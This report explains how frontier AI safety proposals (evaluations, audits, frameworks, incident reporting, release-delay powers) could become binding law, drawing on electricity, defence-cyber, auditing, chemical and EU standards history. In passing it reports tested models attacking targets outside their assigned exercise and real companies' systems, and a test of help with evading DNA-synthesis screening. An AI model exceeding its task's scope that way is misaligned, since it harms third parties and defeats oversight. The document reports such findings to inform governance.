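# How existing standards and regulations can carry frontier AI safety proposals into binding rules

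## What frontier AI safety proposals ask for, and what makes a rule binding

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop these models. Researchers, legislators and the companies themselves have proposed many ways to test the models and check the developers. These proposals become binding only through a law or a contract, often with a technical standard that supplies the detail.

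In a fairly modest example, outside evaluators test whether an unreleased model can carry out a cyberattack unaided, and they report to someone who can delay the release.

Something close to this happened in November 2026, when the AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had no deliberately planted way in and that the model broke into it without human help in every run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) dates the testing to 10–13 November and gives a median cost of $168 per successful attack. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and the institute published its results on 1 December.

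The test had limits because the institute ran it with the model's cyber safeguards off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had launched the model with tighter safeguards, but the statement does not make clear whether the test was the reason.

The British test lacked the last clause of the example proposal. OpenAI could delay its own model, but the decision would then rest with the company that the proposal is meant to check. The institute has no legal power even to see a model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on the developers' goodwill. That goodwill had looked shaky two months earlier, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered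 reports that both companies might keep new models from the institute. In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. His reason, reported in *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026), was that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone.

Voluntary testing can still change a model before release. The evaluation group SecureBio got access to the same model on 26 October to look for biological risks. One of its tests measures whether a model will help someone evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant, with its separate biological filters off, refused only 2.1% of these requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which then supplied a variant that refused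 all of them. This change happened because OpenAI gave SecureBio access and chose to act on the finding.

### Five kinds of proposal

Most frontier AI safety proposals include one or more of five measures: capability evaluation, outside audit, a published safety framework, incident reporting, and a power to delay or withdraw a model.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Zero Energy measured ability. The AI Security Institute has also measured tendency. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), researchers gave an unreleased model an ordinary cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. It did, at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models. People usually call both kinds of test "capability evaluation", but a rule that required only tests of ability would miss results like this one.

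In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for making audits routine because public information rarely shows how a developer ran its evaluations or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Under this proposal, auditors would examine models, see governance records and interview staff.

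A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. The top cyber threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches it by either finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or planning and executing a novel attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical and released it with safeguards. A law can require a developer to publish a framework without requiring the developer to follow it.

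Incident reporting requires a developer to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, for instance when a model under test attacks a real company's systems, as happened several times in 2026. The report comes too late to prevent that incident, but it can inform the next decision. For that, someone has to define which incidents are serious enough to report and how quickly they must be reported.

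The last kind is a power, held by someone other than the developer, to delay a release or withdraw a model already in use. The day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named the lack of this power as a gap in British law. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists such gaps under ten headings. These overlap heavily with the five kinds here, and include powers of access to models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and mandatory incident reports. The committee also goes beyond the five kinds by calling for controls on how developers use models internally and protection for whistleblowers.

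The example proposal combines an evaluation with a power of delay.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

These terms cover different questions, though news reports often use them interchangeably. A law that requires one does not secure the others.

An evaluation produces a measurement, and someone else has to decide what counts as a pass or a fail. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute thought would take a human 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the test could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

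An audit produces a judgement on a claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, checked that argument using a private version of the report and a good deal of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk had been low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider can make that kind of finding only if the developer has a written threshold.

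METR calls this work a review, and its terms show that the practice is still far from a settled profession. For a companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted. An earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions. Audits therefore differ greatly in how much the auditor takes on trust, and Brundage and colleagues propose graded assurance levels to make these differences visible.

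In certification, a body checks an organisation or product against a published standard and attests that it conforms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs one such scheme, Cyber Essentials, for ordinary organisations that want protection from common online attacks. The certificate covers five basic controls, such as firewalls and prompt security updates, and lapses after a year. Customers can rely on it without understanding the controls, but somebody must first agree on the list of controls. For dangerous capabilities in AI models, there is not yet much to put on such a list, and Brundage and colleagues call even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors "nascent".

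In product law, conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets the rules. Accreditation is official confirmation that an auditor or testing body is competent and impartial. Recent US laws and bills use the term independent verification organisation for an approved outside body that assesses AI systems or their developers.

### The instruments

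A proposal can take any of several legal forms, and the same sentence means different things in each.

| Instrument | What it is | What gives it force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary commitment | A public promise by a company that no law requires it to make | Reputation, and sometimes the general law against deceiving customers or investors |
| Technical standard | A specification agreed in a standards body | Nothing, until a law or contract refers to it |
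| Code of practice | Detailed guidance on meeting a duty; under the EU AI Act, a document that model providers may follow to show that they meet theirs | The legal duty behind it |
| Statute | A law passed by a legislature | Authorities and courts |
| Regulation | In Britain and the US, a rule that a ministry or agency makes under a statute; in the EU, a law that applies directly in every member state | Authorities and courts |
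| Licence | Permission without which an activity is illegal | An authority that can refuse or revoke it |
| Purchasing condition | A term that a buyer, often a government, puts into its contracts | Loss of the sale, or a claim for breach of contract |
| Liability | A duty to pay for harm | A court, usually after the harm |

A licence would be the most literal fit for the example proposal, because the developer can't release the model until someone approves it, whereas under most other instruments the release goes ahead unless someone intervenes.

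The line between voluntary and binding is blurrier than the table suggests, mainly because of a legal device called the presumption of conformity. In the EU, this applies to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirement the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is optional, but a company that doesn't must prove by its own means that it meets the law, which is usually harder. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts a voluntary code issued without a governing body behind it only if following the code creates a formal presumption of conformity with a legal duty already in force. This test excludes commitments that anticipate a future law.

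That test concerns legal form, but companies can also face practical pressure to get audited. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits in their purchasing, and they expect insurers to ask for audits before covering AI risks. They also think an audit could help a company show in court that it took reasonable care. If judges came to expect one, liability law would give audits some of the force of a mandate without new legislation. This seems plausible, but it depends on lawsuits that mostly haven't happened yet.

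### Four questions to ask of any rule

How binding a rule is depends on who it covers, what counts as compliance, who checks, and what happens after a breach, more than on its title.

Laws usually define a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The EU AI Act has a threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's frontier law has one at 10^26. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by performance, as anything within a year of the state of the art, because capability is a better indicator of risk. Their definition poses a problem for legislators because someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies to it. A voluntary scheme avoids this problem by covering whoever signs up.

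The example proposal is least developed on compliance. Whether a model "can carry out a cyberattack unaided" depends on the network it attacks. The Last Ones had a planted route and weak defences. Zero Energy had neither and took five months to build, but a model breached it the first time the institute used it. A statute that had named The Last Ones as the required test in April would have been out of date by December. The model's configuration also matters. SecureBio's two figures, 2.1% and 100%, came from variants of one underlying model with different safeguards, and either result would satisfy a rule that only required developers to "test the model". Legislators tend to put the duty in the statute and the detail in a standard or code, which is easier to revise but gives much of the power to whoever writes it.

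The checker may be the developer, an outsider the developer selects, an accredited body or a public authority. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who are expert in how evaluations go wrong and who are independent, which rules out holding shares in the company they evaluate. These criteria are sensible, but so far Anthropic itself applies them to its own evaluators.

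A breach may lead to a fine, a ban, a lost contract, a damages award or nothing at all. The size of the consequence matters because compliance can be very expensive. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises the governance scholar Jonas Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing development gives companies strong reasons to comply only superficially. A fine much smaller than the cost of a month's delay would probably not change that incentive.

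Company commitments do badly on all four counts. Developers design the commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and revise the text on their own, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes.

### From promise to duty

Even so, several binding rules began as promises of this kind. Usually, a company makes a public promise and then writes it up as a framework. A group of companies, a standards body or a regulator turns such frameworks into a shared standard or code, and a legislature passes a law that refers to it. Outside bodies then start to check compliance, and finally an authority can punish a breach.

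With each step, the developer loses control over one of the four answers. A written framework defines compliance, but the developer that wrote it can change the definition until a shared code replaces it. The law determines who is covered, and the last two steps establish who checks compliance and what happens when a developer fails to comply.

Safety frameworks have moved much of the way from voluntary commitments to binding rules. The writer Holden Karnofsky gave them their general form, the "if-then commitment": if a model has a certain dangerous capability, then certain protections must be in place. Karnofsky argued that companies could adopt such commitments without agreeing on whether the danger was near, and that voluntary versions could serve as prototypes for regulation. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness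 in China* credits them with informing binding rules in the EU, California and New York. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly expects informal agreements between states to help bring about treaties. That hope is based on older cases such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, and has not yet been borne out for AI.

Some steps can be skipped. California went from company frameworks to a statute without waiting for a shared standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as letting developers design their own risk management, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Anthropic went straight from a promise to outside checking. It committed to stronger independent assessment in September 2026, and by mid-October it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees.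 This is deeper outside access than most laws require, and Anthropic granted it voluntarily.

Companies can also withdraw safety commitments, and governments can revoke safety rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited a collective action problem, in which a company that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked federal AI safety requirements that rested on an earlier president's executive order. A statute is harder to undo because a legislature has to vote again. In the United States, however, Congress can override a state statute with a federal law (preemption) without putting an equivalent duty in its place.

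## How voluntary standards became law in other industries before AI

American electricity companies followed voluntary reliability standards for almost forty years before Congress made them enforceable. The Pentagon suspended a plan for compulsory outside inspection of defence contractors' cybersecurity four months before it was due to take effect. Other industries either kept their commitments voluntary or made checks compulsory and found that the checkers had missed problems.

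### The electricity grid

The North American power grid joins hundreds of companies, and a mistake at one can cut off another's customers. On 9 November 1965, a badly set relay in Ontario started a chain of failures that left about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without power. In 1968 the industry formed a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write common rules for running the grid. NERC could not fine anyone, and companies complied largely because neighbouring companies expected them to.

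That pressure weakened in the 1990s as power companies began to compete. After two large blackouts in the western states in 1996, NERC itself and a government advisory panel asked Congress for binding standards, but no law followed.

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, the local utility's alarm software failed, and the outage spread to an estimated 50 million people. A joint US-Canadian task force found that several companies had violated NERC's policies and standards. The task force also asked for a law with penalties, according to FERC (2007), the federal energy regulator. Investigators could name the rules that companies had broken because the standards already existed in writing, which was not the case in 1965.

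In August 2005, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under that section, FERC certifies one organisation to write reliability standards for everyone who uses, owns or operates the high-voltage grid. FERC approves each standard or sends it back, and it can order the organisation to change one. Both FERC and the organisation can punish violations. FERC certified NERC in 2006, so the industry's own council kept the job of drafting the standards.

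FERC's 2007 order, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System*, made the first set of NERC standards binding. Of the 107 standards NERC submitted, FERC approved 83 and left 24 pending. It also told NERC to significantly improve 56 of the 83. FERC preferred to have imperfect rules in force while NERC revised them, rather than wait for better drafts. A year earlier, it had warned that a standard must do more than record the "lowest common denominator" of what the industry could agree on.

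Making a usable voluntary standard enforceable took extra work. In November 2006 NERC filed new versions of 20 standards, mostly to add measures of compliance and levels of violation. The requirements stayed the same. A regulator needs these additions to fine violators, though engineers can follow a standard without them. Many of the 24 pending standards had a more serious gap because they left regional bodies to supply the actual criteria. FERC called these "fill-in-the-blank" standards.

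The approved standards became enforceable on 18 June 2007 (FERC, 2007), and violations could then cost up to $1 million a day. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

The law still covered only dangers that had a written standard. In February 2011 cold weather knocked out power stations in Texas, and FERC and NERC staff recommended that owners protect their equipment against frost. NERC responded with a voluntary guideline. Ten years later another freeze cut power to millions of Texans, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards that August, the second time the industry had moved from voluntary guidelines to binding rules after a disaster.

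### Defence contractors' cybersecurity

The Pentagon instead used its contracts to make a standard binding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical standards, lists 110 requirements in Special Publication 800-171 for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on private computer systems. NIST can't make companies follow them, but the Department of Defense added a clause to its contracts that obliged contractors to meet them. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, dates this duty to 2016. About 200,000 companies supply the department.

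For several years the department mostly took these companies at their word. In 2019 its inspector general found that they were not consistently meeting the requirements. From late 2020, contractors had to score their own compliance on a scale from −203 to 110 and file the result. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported 104 in January 2021. According to the Department of Justice, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was −142. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* recounts that MORSECORP kept reporting 104, although it had failed to implement 78% of the required measures. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

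A whistleblower began the case by suing under a law that lets private individuals bring fraud claims on the government's behalf. Self-attestation therefore had some legal force, since a false score could cost a company money. But it took an insider to expose a score that was wrong by 246 points. One settlement can't show how common false scores were. The inspector general's finding is better evidence that the problem was widespread.

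Congress had already asked for something stronger in the defence authorisation act for 2020, which directed the department to develop what Department of Defense (2024) calls a "consistent, comprehensive framework" for contractors' cybersecurity. For most companies, the resulting Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) kept the security requirements the same but changed who checks compliance.

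CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, companies with only basic contract information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and a company that handles defence-related information must pass an assessment by an accredited private firm every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and government assessors check compliance. The department expected about 35% of its contractors to need an outside assessment at Level 2 and 2% to be allowed to assess themselves at that level, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025).

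A government team also inspects the computer systems of each assessment firm before a private accreditation body, the Cyber AB, authorises the firm. This takes time, and the Cyber AB had authorised 92 firms by December 2025. If 35% of 200,000 companies needed an assessment, each firm would have to complete about 760 assessments in every three-year cycle. GAO criticised the department for having no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose.

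The contract rule took effect on 10 November 2025, beginning with self-assessment, and outside certification was due a year later. On 13 July 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended that second phase. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and said that certification was driving innovative companies out of defence work. A companion memo told contracting officers to remove outside certification from their solicitations, and Byte Back (2026) notes that the memo also covered existing contracts. The contract clause, the 110 requirements, self-assessment and some government assessments stayed in force.

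The cost of certification is disputed. The department's estimates ran from $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration put the cost of outside certification at up to about $593,800 per small firm. An assessor's fee alone probably can't explain a gap that large. If the higher figure includes the work of meeting the 110 requirements, much of it is spending that had been required of firms since 2016 and that some had avoided.

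DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that the department asked contractors for their views, including whether commercial security products they already used could count as part of the evidence. The department received more than 1,100 responses, and Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, said that over half of the respondents supported the pause. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026), Davies also argued that an assessment every three years gives only a snapshot of a company's security. Her objection is fair, and Brundage and colleagues make the same one about one-off audits of AI developers. They want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. But Davies conceded that the department had not yet worked out how contractors would prove they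 were following the rules.

The people who built the system objected. Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB called private-sector assessment "the converse of bureaucracy", but accepted that the programme needed to fix duplicated paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. In late October the review task force outlined some short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In December a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon, alleging that the department had bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*).

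For now, the department relies mainly on the method that its own inspector general found wanting in 2019.

### Company auditors after Enron

US law has required outside audits of listed companies since the 1930s. For most of that time, the accounting profession wrote its own auditing standards, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. The energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships it kept off its books. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, another large firm, Deloitte & Touche, completed a routine peer review of Andersen and gave Andersen's quality controls a clean report.

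The telecoms company WorldCom, another Andersen client, collapsed the following summer, and Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work, sets auditing standards and disciplines offenders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its standards. The act also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

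In 2003 the board adopted the profession's existing auditing standards on an interim basis, much as FERC later adopted NERC's. The main change was who judged the auditors. But inspection has not made audits reliably good. In its 2023 inspections the board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it examined, although it deliberately picks riskier ones.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a non-profit whose standards need final approval from government, and it could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. No body has that role across the industry today, although some US states have begun to write rules for AI auditors.

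### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. In the late 1980s the main US trade association for chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required every member to commit to ten principles and six codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. In the programme's first decade the association did not require outside verification or expel members that fell short.

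In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of the programme reduced their emissions faster than other firms, after accounting for plant size and industry. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry.

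Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that poor performers could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it required, because nobody would punish them.

Firms chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the study could not capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. Neither study found any sign that Responsible Care reduced pollution, though it would be rash to conclude that the programme increased it. The association made outside certification compulsory in the 2000s.

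Neither study would have been possible without the Toxics Release Inventory, a compulsory reporting scheme that Congress created in 1986, also in response to Bhopal. Its data allowed outsiders to test the voluntary programme. A law can therefore be worth having even if it only requires companies to disclose comparable figures.

### Two failures of compulsory checking

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a safety certificate, required by EU law, from TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company that the authorities had approved. For years PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV reviewed PIP's documents and quality system, but announced its visits in advance, which gave staff time to hide the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were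 rupturing unusually often. By then at least 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

Victims sued TÜV, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or look at the manufacturer's business records. They had to act only once they had evidence that something might be wrong. That same year, the EU adopted a new regulation on medical devices, which requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

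In aviation, the regulator itself can delay a new aircraft, because an American airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, it delegated most of the certification work to a unit inside Boeing.

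The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. A congressional investigation later published an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve such employees individually and manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

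The example proposal combines an outside test with a power of delay, and these two cases show how each can fail. PIP's outside checker never tested the product. The FAA could have delayed the 737 MAX, but Boeing employees did the checking, and not everything they knew reached the FAA. A law could include both safeguards and still repeat either failure, for example if the evaluators tested a different variant of the model from the one the developer released.

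### When voluntary standards harden

A disaster seems to make legislation much easier, but it is neither necessary nor enough. Disasters preceded the electricity law and the auditing law, but CMMC followed an inspector general's report and a steady loss of data to foreign hackers, with no single event behind it. Several disasters also produced no binding standards for the conduct that caused them. The 1965 blackout led to a voluntary council, and the 1996 blackouts led to proposals that Congress did not pass.

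Binding rules more regularly followed a standard that already existed. NERC, NIST and the accounting profession had each written standards before the government made any compulsory. Legislators could then refer to the text or appoint a body to adopt it, without settling the technical details themselves. Existing standards also helped make the case for a law, because investigators could show that companies had agreed to rules and then broken them.

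In each case, a legal instrument then made the voluntary standard binding. Banking standards work similarly. An international committee writes them, and national authorities make them binding. Only another vote in Congress could end NERC's role, but the Pentagon set aside outside certification with two memos. It is now up to a court to decide whether that was lawful.

Governments tend to start overseeing auditors and assessors late. Congress created the PCAOB almost seventy years after it first required audits, and the EU imposed surprise visits only after the PIP breast implant scandal. CMMC, the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification program, is the exception, because the department planned for accredited assessors from the beginning. This made the system more trustworthy in principle, but also slower and more expensive to start, which gave its opponents an argument against it.

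The evidence in this section comes from cases that are well known because something dramatic happened in them. Most voluntary standards never become law, and few people write their histories. Finding out whether a written standard makes a law more likely would require counting the standards that legislatures ignored for decades. Industries also write standards to head off legislation, and critics have long seen Responsible Care as an example. When this works, the standard delays the law, and the case is missing from any list of standards that became law.

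Making a standard binding does not necessarily make anything safer. The electricity case shows that a voluntary standard can become binding, but it is much weaker evidence that this improves safety, because no comparable grid stayed voluntary over the same years. Of the cases here, only Responsible Care has studies with a comparison group, and they cover a programme without sanctions. Those studies are a good reason to distrust purely voluntary schemes, but they don't measure how well compulsory ones work.

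The timescales may not carry over to AI either. Rules for power lines or office networks stay useful for years, and the Pentagon still relies on the 2020 version of NIST's list. A test of an AI model can stop being useful within months, as The Last Ones did. A legislature that copied the approach used for electricity would therefore need a standards body able to replace a test within months and a regulator able to approve the replacement just as fast, whereas FERC took almost a year to rule on NERC's first set of standards.

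## European product-safety standards and the AI Act's high-risk rules, 1985 to 2026

Since 1985 the European Union has left much of the technical detail of its product laws to private standards bodies. Before then, governments negotiated that detail in the laws themselves, which could take years for a single type of product. The AI Act of 2024 uses the same method for AI systems in sensitive roles, such as sorting job applications. The Commission, the EU's executive, first requested AI standards in 2023, and the first one gained legal effect in October 2026.

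### How a European standard gains legal effect

The 1985 reform, the New Approach, limited product laws to "essential requirements", which set the result a product must achieve. Machinery law, for example, requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts. The standard EN ISO 13857 gives safe distances between a guard and the hazard for openings of different sizes, so an engineer can check a machine with a tape measure.

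The Commission starts the process by sending a standardisation request to one or more of three organisations. CENELEC covers electrical engineering, ETSI covers telecommunications, and CEN covers most other fields. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. A committee of experts drafts the standard, anyone can comment through a national body during a public enquiry, and the national members normally vote on the final text. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and the request. If it approves, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. *When the technical meets the political* (johansen.se) cites a Commission estimate of more than 3,600 such standards over 30 years.

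In 2016, in a case about crushed rock that had damaged a building in Dublin, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission accepted that it must therefore closely monitor the drafting of these standards and assess the final text. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard but cannot rewrite its technical content.

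Manufacturers of most low-risk products declare conformity themselves. For riskier products, the law requires a certificate from a notified body, an outside certifier that a member state has approved and notified to the Commission. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for PIP's breast implants.

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards process fails, for example because the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but they are harder to ignore because a company that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. In its February reply, the Commission said it had no plans to use this power for AI and preferred to support the standards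 bodies and perhaps fill gaps with guidance.

### Who checks a high-risk AI system

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. An AI system also counts as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check. An MRI scanner with AI in it could qualify this way.

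Articles 9 to 15 set the essential requirements. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage risks, use suitable data and keep technical documentation. It must also build in logging and human oversight, give clear instructions, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for doing all this consistently.

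Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet whichever requirements the standard covers. Under Article 43, providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit. A medical device goes through the notified body that medical-device law already requires.

Under an unusual rule, a provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can choose between assessing itself and going to a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. A finished standard therefore makes outside checking optional for providers that fully apply it, so the people who write the standard help decide how often it happens.

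### One standard in force and several in draft

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Seven Commission officials were following its work in early 2026, but they could not vote and did not draft standards. According to a 2026 sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, JTC 21 had 18 published standards and 35 in development. Most of the 18 don't directly support the AI Act. One, for example, sets out the skills a professional AI ethicist should have.

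CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the Act, which covers quality management systems. The standard's Official Journal reference took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The table shows the main standards' progress as of December 2026, based on the latest published records.

| Standard | Subject | Stage |
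| --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | In the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Draft, sent for public enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (Article 12) | Draft, sent for public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Draft, sent for public enquiry on 7 May 2026 |

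The standards are behind schedule. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, an entry in a commercial standards catalogue, lists 12 February 2025 as the due date for the enquiry on the logging standard, which opened more than fifteen months later. The enquiry on the cybersecurity standard opened about eight months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The cybersecurity standard is now planned for publication in January 2027 and the logging standard on 30 May 2027.

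After a standard is published, the Commission still has to review it before it takes legal effect. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. At that pace, the logging standard would take effect around the start of September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Another delay like the last one would be several times longer than that margin.

### Why the standards were late

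JTC 21 began work while its requirements were still changing. The Commission sent its first request in 2023, before the EU had agreed on the final text of the Act, and replaced it with an amended one in 2025. The subject was also unusual for engineers, because Article 9 and neighbouring articles protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The European Commission (2025) conceded that bringing such rights into product-safety law "might appear as a new challenge".

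In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission also judged ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act.

By October 2025 CEN and CENELEC had agreed on an emergency measure that let a draft with a positive enquiry skip the formal vote, with the committee dealing with comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This saves time but means publishing a text with known objections to it. EN 18286 may not have needed the shortcut, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* records the close of a formal vote on 11 June 2026.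 Even so, almost a year passed from the start of its public enquiry until it took legal effect.

### The AI Omnibus

The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. On 8 July the EU adopted an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law postponed the duties for these stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

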